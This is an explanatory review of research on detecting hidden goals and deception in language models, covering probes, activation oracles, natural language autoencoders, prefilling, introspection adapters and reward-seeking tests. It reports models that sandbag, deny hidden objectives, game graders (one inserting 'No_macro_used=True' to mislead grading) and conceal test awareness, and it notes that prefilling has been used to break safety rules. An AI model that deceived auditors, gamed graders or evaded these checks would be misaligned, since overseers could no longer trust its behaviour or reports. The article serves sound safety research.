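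The probes had a clearer advantage on political questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. With the added question, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest Qwen model, while the models' own answers scored between 0.70 and 0.96. Hollinsworth and colleagues made this test easier by using only answers that a judge rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of all answers. For some models, the honest answers came from as few as two questions, so a probe might partly have distinguished topics rather than honesty from deception.

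### A goal that depends on the persona

The eighth organism promotes Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power, but only when its instructions describe the user as a paying business customer. For a user on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. It tells both kinds of user that it has no hidden goal.

The probe caught 94% of these lies when the model was talking to business customers, at a 2% false-positive rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for each kind of user, and that the one for free users does not "believe" it has a hidden goal. If so, the probe is right in both cases. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would get a sincere denial from a model that misleads business customers, and no improvement in lie detection would help. The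 auditor would have to find the circumstances in which the model has the goal, much like finding a trigger.

The researchers explain the poor result on the maths organism in a similar way. In its reasoning, this organism tends to write that it is "trained to underperform" rather than that it underperforms. They suspect it does not fully believe it has the goal while answering questions about that goal. When they put a maths question and the organism's answer earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

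That explanation could excuse any lie that a probe misses, since one can always say that the model did not believe it was lying. It also fits poorly with how the lies were selected, because the researchers kept only those for which a monitor found signs of the hidden goal in the written reasoning. Another possible cause of the improvement is that a wrong answer in the conversation makes the transcript contradict the denial, so the lie is more like the ones in FIBS. The probe can detect the lie under some conditions, but an auditor who did not know about the maths behaviour would have no reason to create those conditions.

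### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure success. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy at a threshold set on everyday text, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. A probe that catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of

(0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69,

which is close to the 0.65 of the Did-You-Lie probe. The newer probe also had an easier threshold to meet, because the researchers set it on honest answers from the same organism.

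The newer probes do rank answers better. Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to the earlier experiment, with honest answers to control questions. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven shared organisms, against 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS scored 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The larger probe therefore accounts for about half of the improvement when compared with the best single layer, and all of it when compared with the worst. In the first case, the rest comes from the training data and other differences between the experiments.

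A large probe may not be necessary, though. In the main test, which used the added question and the difference between the two replies, the averaged linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe. Using several layers and asking a suitable question seem to have made up for most of the difference in size. The researchers did not vary the training data separately on these organisms, so FIBS's contribution is unknown.

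Filtering probably improves the results of both studies, though it does not explain much of the gap. Both kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden goal, so the models they tested were explicitly thinking about what they were hiding. Hollinsworth and colleagues also discarded honest denials if a monitor found something suspicious in the reasoning. A model that conceals a goal without stating it in its reasoning could be harder to detect than the models in either study.

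A probe that catches 40% of lies could still be useful to an auditor. If a model lied in response to all 50 questions about one goal, the probe would flag about 20 of the answers, compared with about one if they were all honest. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably are not, because a probe that misreads a model on one question is likely to misread it on similar ones. To set the threshold, the auditor would also need some answers known to be honest.

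### What a probe has learned to recognise

A probe can do well on the kind of deception it was trained on and badly on another kind because it has learned something that merely accompanied the lies in training. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on a small Llama model's role-playing lies and tested it on sandbagging, where its AUROC was 0.606. A probe trained directly on sandbagging reached 0.869 using only the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations varied most, so the activations contained the relevant information.

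Yoo and Skapars then searched for a better subset of the 100 directions. With about 14 of them, a probe trained on the role-playing lies reached an AUROC of 0.832 on sandbagging, but the search used labelled examples of sandbagging. When a language model instead chose the directions that seemed to represent deception in general, the AUROC rose only to 0.662. The language model's selection worked much better on reports that concealed insider trading, raising the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881.

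The wording of a lie can also mislead a probe. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied a part of Liars' Bench in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On the Llama answers, checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. The researchers therefore also ran a comparison limited to replies with the exact wording "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

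The researchers tested directions computed from a model playing honest and deceptive characters. When Llama's lies and honest replies had identical wording, these directions separated them no better than random directions did. Another direction came from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, all followed by the same scripted denial. It separated the identically worded lies and honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. When the researchers set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

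*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that training data sometimes cannot determine what a probe measures. In the paper's example, a game's instructions give a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and tell it to report that number to allies and the other number to rivals. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true number on conversations with allies, in which the model is honest. In these conversations, the true number is always the same as the answer the model should give, so a probe for one has exactly the same training data as a probe for the other. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

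With rivals, the two are always opposite. Using the expected answer instead of the true number as the label therefore swaps the two groups that the AUROC compares, so

AUROC for the true number + AUROC for the expected answer = 1.

A probe that tracks the expected answer will therefore score near 0 as a truth detector, which may make it look as though the model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. In the last layer, a probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number, while one fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

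Testing a probe on additional honest conversations does not solve the problem. In a Llama model told to deceive rivals, two probes from different versions of the instructions were both perfectly accurate with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Aliasing does not always reverse a probe's scores. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the number, and probes fitted on their conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals.

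The game is much simpler than lying about a goal. The instructions state the number, so a probe may be finding a copy of it rather than anything the model has concluded. When models had to work out the number themselves, none of those tested reliably deceived rivals. The probe fitted on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples. Adding its direction to the Gemma model's activations made almost none of the false answers truthful, so the model may not use the information the probe finds.

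By this argument, if a probe trained on honest behaviour scores below chance on lies, that still does not show that the model no longer represents the truth. The probe may instead have learned to track the expected answer. To tell which is the case, researchers need correctly labelled training examples of the model lying, where the truth and the expected answer differ. A defender who has never caught the model lying has none. FIBS is a partial substitute because its lies come mostly from other models and situations, so the defender depends on the probe transferring to the lies they need to detect.

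## Turning activations into words

A probe tests for one property, which someone has to choose before training it. An investigator who does not know what a model is hiding may never think to test for the right property. Other methods translate activations into words, so the investigator can read what the model represents and form a suspicion from that.

### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

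A language model's final step multiplies the last layer's activations by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations h of an earlier layer:

p = softmax(Uh),

where softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The investigator reads a ranked list of tokens. If a model is hiding the word "tree", that word may rank high in a middle layer even though the model never writes it. The method can only return single tokens, so it is less useful for a goal that takes a sentence to describe.

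A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions d and the constant b so that the sum approximates h while nearly all the strengths f are zero. For each input, the investigator gets a short list of active directions, called features. These have no names, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common.

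Investigators may not need the second network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can concisely describe what a model's individual neurons do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, their colleague at Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can study those neurons directly.

### How an activation oracle works

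An activation oracle returns sentences instead of a list. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they were studying. One model they studied had been trained to play the game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it.

The investigator first sends the suspect a prompt and records its activations v in one layer, for instance at the token that marks the start of its reply. The investigator then writes a prompt for the oracle, consisting of the layer's number, a placeholder token for each recorded list of activations, and a question such as "What is the secret word?". While the oracle processes this prompt, a program changes the oracle's own activations h at each placeholder, just after the second layer:

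h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. For example, if |h| is 10 and |v| is 400, it shrinks v to a fortieth of its size. This lets the same oracle accept activations from different layers, whose sizes can differ greatly. The oracle then writes its answer, which in the Taboo example identified both the game and the word "tree".

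An untrained copy of the model does poorly at this, so Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples. In some, the oracle received activations from conversations in which the model had been told to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and answered questions about that behaviour. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive or a statement true. In about 600,000 examples, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the passage that produced the activations. These examples need no labels, so researchers can generate them from any text.

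Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on a newer processor for a model with 70 billion. All the training activations came from the original models, before anyone had fine-tuned them to hide something. The oracles therefore had to work on models that differed from the ones used in training.

Adding more kinds of training example generally helped, and the oracle trained on the full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that trains models to answer questions about other models, published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*. A trillion parameters is about 14 times the size of the largest open model in the original experiments.

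### Models that keep a secret

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on three kinds of model that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. The first kind was a set of 20 Taboo models, each with its own secret word. The gender models answered as if every user were of one sex, but denied knowing the user's sex when asked. The hidden-instruction model received instructions in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and it decoded and followed them without revealing them.

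For each model, the researchers recorded activations while it deflected direct questions about its secret, then asked the oracle one question. On the Taboo models, the oracle gave the right word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which used the logit lens. On hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. On the gender models, it also beat the best earlier method, which used sparse autoencoders.

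The comparison with black-box methods was closer. The best one started a message in the user's turn with words such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it, much as Microsoft's scanner gets a model to repeat its training data. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret. The black-box method did better on hidden instructions because, as Anthropic explains, prompting can get that model to reveal what it has decoded.

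The oracle's 21% success rate means it got about four in five words wrong. Its guesses can still be useful when they are easy to test. An investigator who suspects "tree" can ask the Taboo model for more hints and check whether they fit the word.

Oracles recover less when the information is more detailed. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions when asked directly, so asking a model directly works much better than using an oracle if the model will answer.

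Oracles can also interpret the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of its base model. On six models trained to give bad advice, this approach identified the subject of the advice about as well as Minder and colleagues' method did.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the activations

An oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that does without one. It uses two copies of the suspect model. The verbalizer receives activations h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activations. Training adjusts both copies to minimise

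the average of ‖h − r(z)‖²,

where r(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea resembles checking a translation by translating it back. Slava Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, makes this comparison in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

To measure success, the researchers used the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − r(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

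where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose, which suggests that the two copies had developed a private code. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and described what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each, and the two copies learned from these descriptions. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the final descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning.

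The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Each token of text from the model under investigation also needs its own description, so reading a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used the autoencoders to check Claude models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the first Russian word appeared, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they found them.

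In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had given a different number. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces influences through the network supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

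The evidence of deception was stronger for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a programming task without macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions of its activations presented this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model never wrote that it intended to do so.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. This method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion.

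Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the rate changed when it should. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. It also rose when they added a direction associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted it. The rate is therefore useful for comparing tests, but it does not give the share of cases in which the model suspected it was being tested. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions mentioned an evaluation less often than the model's own writing did, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a long reply.

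The hardest case was a model with a hidden objective, a variant of the one trained to exploit the biases of reward models. It had learned about these biases from invented documents, including a fictitious Oxford study, but the autoencoder had not been trained on any of them. On nine prompts, some of them ordinary, such as a request for an omelette recipe, the autoencoder's descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, and some named the Oxford study. The descriptions also helped investigator agents find the cause of the model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, which was one of the biases, but none for the idea that connected the biases.

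This success depended on the choice of layer. The autoencoder was just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found signs of the objective. Autoencoders placed two-thirds of the way through produced text about particular biases but not about reward models. An investigator who does not know the objective would lack such earlier work and have to try several layers.

### Plausible inventions

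The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one description cited a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that longer training did not reduce such errors. Statements about the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations.

Oracles make similar errors. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights while it reasoned through problems. They judged 49.4% of the answers too vague to be informative. Others were specific but wrong. While the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle produced an answer about being unsure how many fish were in a pond. When asked what number the model was about to give, the oracle output 10 for sums whose answers ranged from −8369 to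 2408.

Even when an oracle's answer is correct, it may not come from the model's hidden state. Much of an oracle's training consists of reconstructing nearby text, so the oracle may be repeating what the model has just read or written. It may also make inferences that the model has not made. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has picked up several clues that a user is Irish but has not inferred it. An oracle could combine the clues and wrongly report that the model believes the user is Irish.

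To test whether the oracle's answers reflected the model's hidden state or nearby text, Jakkli and colleagues gave the model pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then inserted the same neutral words into the model's reasoning on both problems and gave the oracle only the activations at those words. If the oracle detected the model's confusion, it should have answered differently for the two problems. The oracle gave the same verdict for both in 53 of 54 cases, and in 59% of cases it reported missing information even though the problem was complete.

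The researchers also asked the oracle whether the model had changed its answer to please the user. The oracle's best AUROC was 0.60, while a probe on the same activations reached 0.77. Neither figure is reliable, because there were only ten prompts of each kind and the researchers tested the probe on its own training examples.

These conditions were harder than those in the original experiments, because the model was an ordinary one and the oracles had not trained on long written reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that they may have used the oracles for the wrong tasks. In their tests, an oracle could detect a pirate direction added to the model's activations even when it was too weak to visibly affect the text. They suggest that oracles do well on model organisms because narrow fine-tuning also shifts activations in a constant direction. Cywiński and colleagues had made this less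 likely by mixing 90% ordinary conversation into the training of the Taboo and gender models, but that may not have removed the shift completely. *Building better activation oracles*, a later attempt to fix the oracles' problems, made them easier to use but only marginally more capable.

### Blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles were worse at reading a suspect model after training on that model's own activations. They trained Taboo models with five secret words, then trained oracles on activations from the original model and from each Taboo model. The table shows how often an oracle identified the secret of a model that readily gave hints.

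| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Taboo model with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Taboo model with the same word | 35% | 51% |

The 94% can't be compared with the 21% in the earlier experiment, because that experiment used a different base model, different prompts and 20 secret words instead of five. The important result is the drop within the table. An oracle trained on the model that hid "leaf" became bad at reporting "leaf" but could still report "moon", even when one model hid both words. On models trained to refuse questions about their secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

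The oracle still encoded the secret word. A probe on its activations could identify the word, and undoing the oracle's training in its middle layers made the word more probable again. The oracle probably learned to leave the word out because it was present in all the training activations but was never part of a correct answer.

Defenders who have no clean base model face this problem because they must build the oracle from the suspect model. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues built oracles from models that already had a quirk, and the oracles rarely identified it. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) covers their post. Natural language autoencoders may be less vulnerable, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from the model that had the hidden objective, but that is a single case.

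### Checking an answer

An investigator can start by asking the oracle the same question without any activations, or with activations from a clean model. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not come from the suspect model's activations. Jakkli and colleagues needed this check when they studied Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive subjects. Their oracle, built from a Qwen model, already contained the censored facts and answered at least as well without activations as with them.

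An ordinary language model can then try to answer the same question using only the text that the suspect model was processing. Jakkli and colleagues did this for 2,300 points at which a model stopped to reconsider its reasoning. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason at about 10% of them, which fell to about 5% after excluding cases that a language model could solve from the text. Rewording the question is also worthwhile, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes in wording moved their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

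An investigator can check an autoencoder's description against those from neighbouring tokens, because true statements recur more often than false ones. It also helps a little to delete a statement and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true statements worsens it more on average, but the difference is too noisy to settle a single case. Transluce's *Predictive Concept Decoders* are easier to check because they first reduce the activations to a short list of concepts and answer only from that list. An investigator can therefore see what an answer is based on.

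These checks all concern where an answer came from. To find out whether it is true, the investigator has to test it on the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a poem in which Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the change worked cleanly only about half the time. To test for a suspected goal in the same way, the investigator would create a situation in which that goal would change the model's behaviour.

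The oracle may often give no answer about a planted backdoor, which leaves the investigator with nothing to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put its trigger into words even when other methods can detect the trigger. As with probes, there may also be little to find in the activations unless the prompt contains the trigger.

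## Questioning a model and testing what it aims at

Anyone who can prompt a model can ask it whether it is hiding something. Interpreting the answer is harder, because a model may deny a hidden objective it has or confess to one it doesn't have.

### False confessions

Cooney and colleagues asked two models 22 yes-or-no questions about goals and training. The models were the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and a copy that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this, following Anthropic's model with a hidden objective.

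The ordinary model wrongly confessed on four questions. It answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden" objective, and whether it had a goal that it was not meant to disclose to users, but no when asked whether it had a "secret" objective. The trained copy also gave four incriminating answers, so an investigator who counted confessions could not have told the two models apart. Three of the trained copy's confessions were true, but in the fourth it claimed a secret objective to take over the world. It denied its real objective on eight other questions.

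Some models falsely confess more often than others. On 11 questions about sandbagging, the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B wrongly confessed on three, a smaller Llama on six, and three models from Google and OpenAI on none. When asked about four hidden behaviours that it did not have, Llama 3.3 70B confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

A confession therefore needs a control, and the best one is to ask the same questions of the model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. Here, the ordinary Llama had also given two of the copy's three true confessions, so the only answer that pointed to the training was the copy's admission that it would exploit a new reward-model bias if someone told it about one. The investigator can also ask about goals that the suspect model almost certainly lacks. The copy's claim about taking over the world suggests that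 it sometimes answers yes for no good reason. Neither control helps with false denials.

### Sampling outside the assistant's role

When developers train a model to conceal something, they mostly train it to do so in the replies it writes as an assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues describe three techniques that get text from the model in other ways.

In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My hidden goal is", and the model continues from there. A model that would have opened with a denial has to continue an admission instead. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), earlier researchers used prefilling to make models break their safety rules, to get DeepSeek-R1 to discuss forbidden political topics, and to recover hints about hidden objectives.

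The investigator can also have the model write the user's next message. If training suppressed a secret only in the assistant's replies, the model may still reveal it when writing as the user. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tried many combinations of an assistant's reply and the opening of a user's message, and found that success depends heavily on the conversation that comes before. One opening used for the Taboo models was "Here's my guess for your secret word:".

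Plain text completion removes the conversation markers. The model then continues a document, as it did in pretraining, and habits it learned in conversations may have less influence.

These techniques make controls even more necessary. Starting a reply with "My hidden goal is" prompts the model to name a goal whether or not it has one, so the investigator has to try the same words on a clean model. A developer can also train a model to resist these techniques. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model organisms not to confess, they included prefilled replies among the attempts to extract a confession. Models confessed least when this training both rewarded the cleaned-up replies and penalised the original confessions.

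### Censored models as a natural test

Most tests of these techniques use models that researchers have trained to keep a secret. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead used Chinese models that their developers had trained to avoid politically sensitive topics. These models often refuse or state falsehoods when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have learned the facts.

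The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their techniques and 90 for the test. To establish the facts, they took 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, and split them into single claims. They kept the more than 1,500 claims that appeared at least three times and that another model had verified. A language model then checked which of these facts each answer stated or contradicted.

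Prefilling and text completion both brought out more of the facts. For text completion, the model continued a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" evades the question, followed by the words "Unbiased AI:". Having the model write the user's turn produced less honest answers than ordinary questioning. The larger Qwen model usually finished the user's message and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was still censored. The smaller one stopped after a few words. This technique had worked well on some models trained to keep secrets, so a technique that works on such models may not work on censored ones.

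Fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects had the largest effect on the smaller model. Over ten answers to each question, the share of facts it revealed rose from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also helped, as did placing 16 unrelated questions and answers before the sensitive question. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some techniques work by impairing the model's ability to censor itself rather than by making it more honest. Text completion and the unrelated examples also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, although no technique removed all the falsehoods.

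The censored models were also good at recognising their own false answers, nearly matching GPT-4.1 mini, provided that the researchers presented each answer as another model's work. But when the researchers asked the smaller Qwen model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

Finding a hidden objective is harder than this test, because the researchers here knew which topics to ask about and could check the answers against facts about the world. If an "Unbiased AI" in a transcript describes the secret goals of a "Chinese AI", the model may be writing fiction, and the investigator has no list of facts to check the description against.

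### Training a model to report what it has learned

Instead of looking for a prompt that works, researchers can train a model to describe its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that one can add to a model and remove again. They fine-tuned 682 models from shared base models, each with known behaviours, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter A to work on many of these models, minimising

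the average over models i, questions x and descriptions y of −log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A).

Here M is the base model, Δᵢ is the change to its weights that planted behaviour i, and y is a correct description of that behaviour. The questions are general, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. Since they do not mention the behaviour, the adapter can only succeed by making the model draw on Δᵢ. A second stage of training, meant to discourage invented behaviours, used pairs of reports and made the more accurate report in each pair more probable.

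The researchers tested adapters for Llama 3.3 70B on models unlike those used in training:

- With the adapter, an investigator agent identified the hidden behaviour of Sheshadri and colleagues' model organisms in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.
- Nine models had learned to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. A summary of the adapter's reports, cut down to five guesses, included this willingness 57.8% of the time. The reports never mentioned the cipher.
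- The model that exploits reward-model biases admitted to 16 of its 52 biases, up from 2 without the adapter. It never stated the objective that connected them.
- On the sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' experiment, 33.0% of responses described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on model organisms that did not sandbag.

The last result is weak evidence about any single model. If one model in ten sandbagged, such a response would raise the probability that the model giving it did so from 10% to about 19%. As with probes, further responses from the same model would not be independent evidence.

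Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false-positive rate. On a model without the planted behaviours, it tends to describe behaviours from its own training set. It also works less well on behaviours that were already in the base model when the adapter's training began. Correct reports fell from 22% to 8% for one such behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another. This matters to a defender whose base model may be compromised.

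Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. They asked each version 100 questions five times and counted a question as a success if any of the five responses described the behaviour that version was trained to show. The success rate was 100% for a version that inserted French phrases into English replies, though the adapter may have been trained on that behaviour. The rate was 0% for a version that switched to French entirely, and at least 99% of that version's responses confidently described some other behaviour.

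Across the eight versions, 59% of responses described invented behaviours. One version was a control, fine-tuned on ordinary human-written answers with nothing hidden, and most of the wrong reports about it also described invented quirks. The adapter might have done better on a larger model, since Shenoy and colleagues found that accuracy rises with model size. But an auditor who does not know the answer cannot tell whether a confident report is correct.

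Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a separate adapter for each suspect model. It compares the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts, then trains the adapter to keep the difference active while the model describes itself. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and the share of invented reports fell to 29%. However, the method requires the suspect model's fine-tuning data, which few defenders have.

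The reports might also describe the training data rather than the model. To check, the researchers took the model that switched to French and applied their method at five stages of its training. Correct reports appeared for at most 8% of the questions before the model had learned to respond to its trigger, and for more than half afterwards. The adapters were all trained on the same data, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned, at least for this behaviour.

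### A second persona that reviews each reply

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) also train an adapter, but theirs is for reviewing a particular reply. The model first answers the user with the adapter switched off, so the training cannot change the model's normal behaviour. The adapter is then switched on, and the model is instructed to review the reply honestly. Its review ends in a pass or a fail.

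To produce training examples, the researchers gave each model a task with one of two sets of instructions. One was neutral, and the other encouraged a particular fault, such as flattering the author of an essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote reviews of the answers, using its access to the instructions behind each one. An outside reviewer would see only the answer, so the model being trained should do better by using information about itself than by imitating such a reviewer. After filtering, the researchers had 28,321 examples on 11 topics from six models.

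They then tested the method on the Llama model that exploits reward-model biases. The biases are fictional, so nobody can recognise them all from general knowledge. The table gives the share of replies that each reviewer judged correctly.

| Reviewer | Replies that exploited a bias | Clean replies |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
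| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The same, with related topics left out of training | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The ordinary Llama found 46.1% of the bad replies suspicious, even though it had never learned about the biases. The rest of the improvement probably comes from the model's own knowledge. Its reviews often named the bias, and many cited the fictitious Oxford study.

This knowledge may be more about the model's training than about what happened while it wrote the reply. In the most accurate versions, the model processes the whole conversation again with the adapter on, so it no longer has the original activations. Versions that kept them classified only 85% to 87% of replies correctly overall. The researchers also tried two to four instructions for each version and reported results for the best one, which inflates them somewhat.

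The method transferred well to most topics left out of training. On a Qwen model, it judged 90.6% of replies on such topics correctly, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. It did very badly on fabricated statistics unless the training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, and so have no known falsehood to report.

### Setting two possible aims against each other

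A model can also have an aim that it cannot describe or will not admit, even after training. Its choices may reveal the aim if an investigator can find a situation where different aims lead to different choices.

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically. More tests of the same kind do not tell them apart, because a reward-seeking model will also do whatever it believes the test's grader rewards.

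If a prompt describes a conflict between what the grader prefers and what the users prefer, capable models may recognise it as a test. In one trial, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that choice. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore put the conflict into the model's beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of invented documents about what each party prefers. The documents never describe how models respond, so the model cannot simply copy a behaviour from them.

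Teaching a model what one party wanted did not, by itself, reveal whom the model aimed to please. A model organism trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style of code. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that aims only to please users might follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

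The researchers therefore taught two copies of a model opposite versions of the conflict. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's answers that use double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double),

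where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is then 1.39 − (−0.85) = 2.24, and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A general habit of using double quotation marks would raise both rates and largely cancel out.

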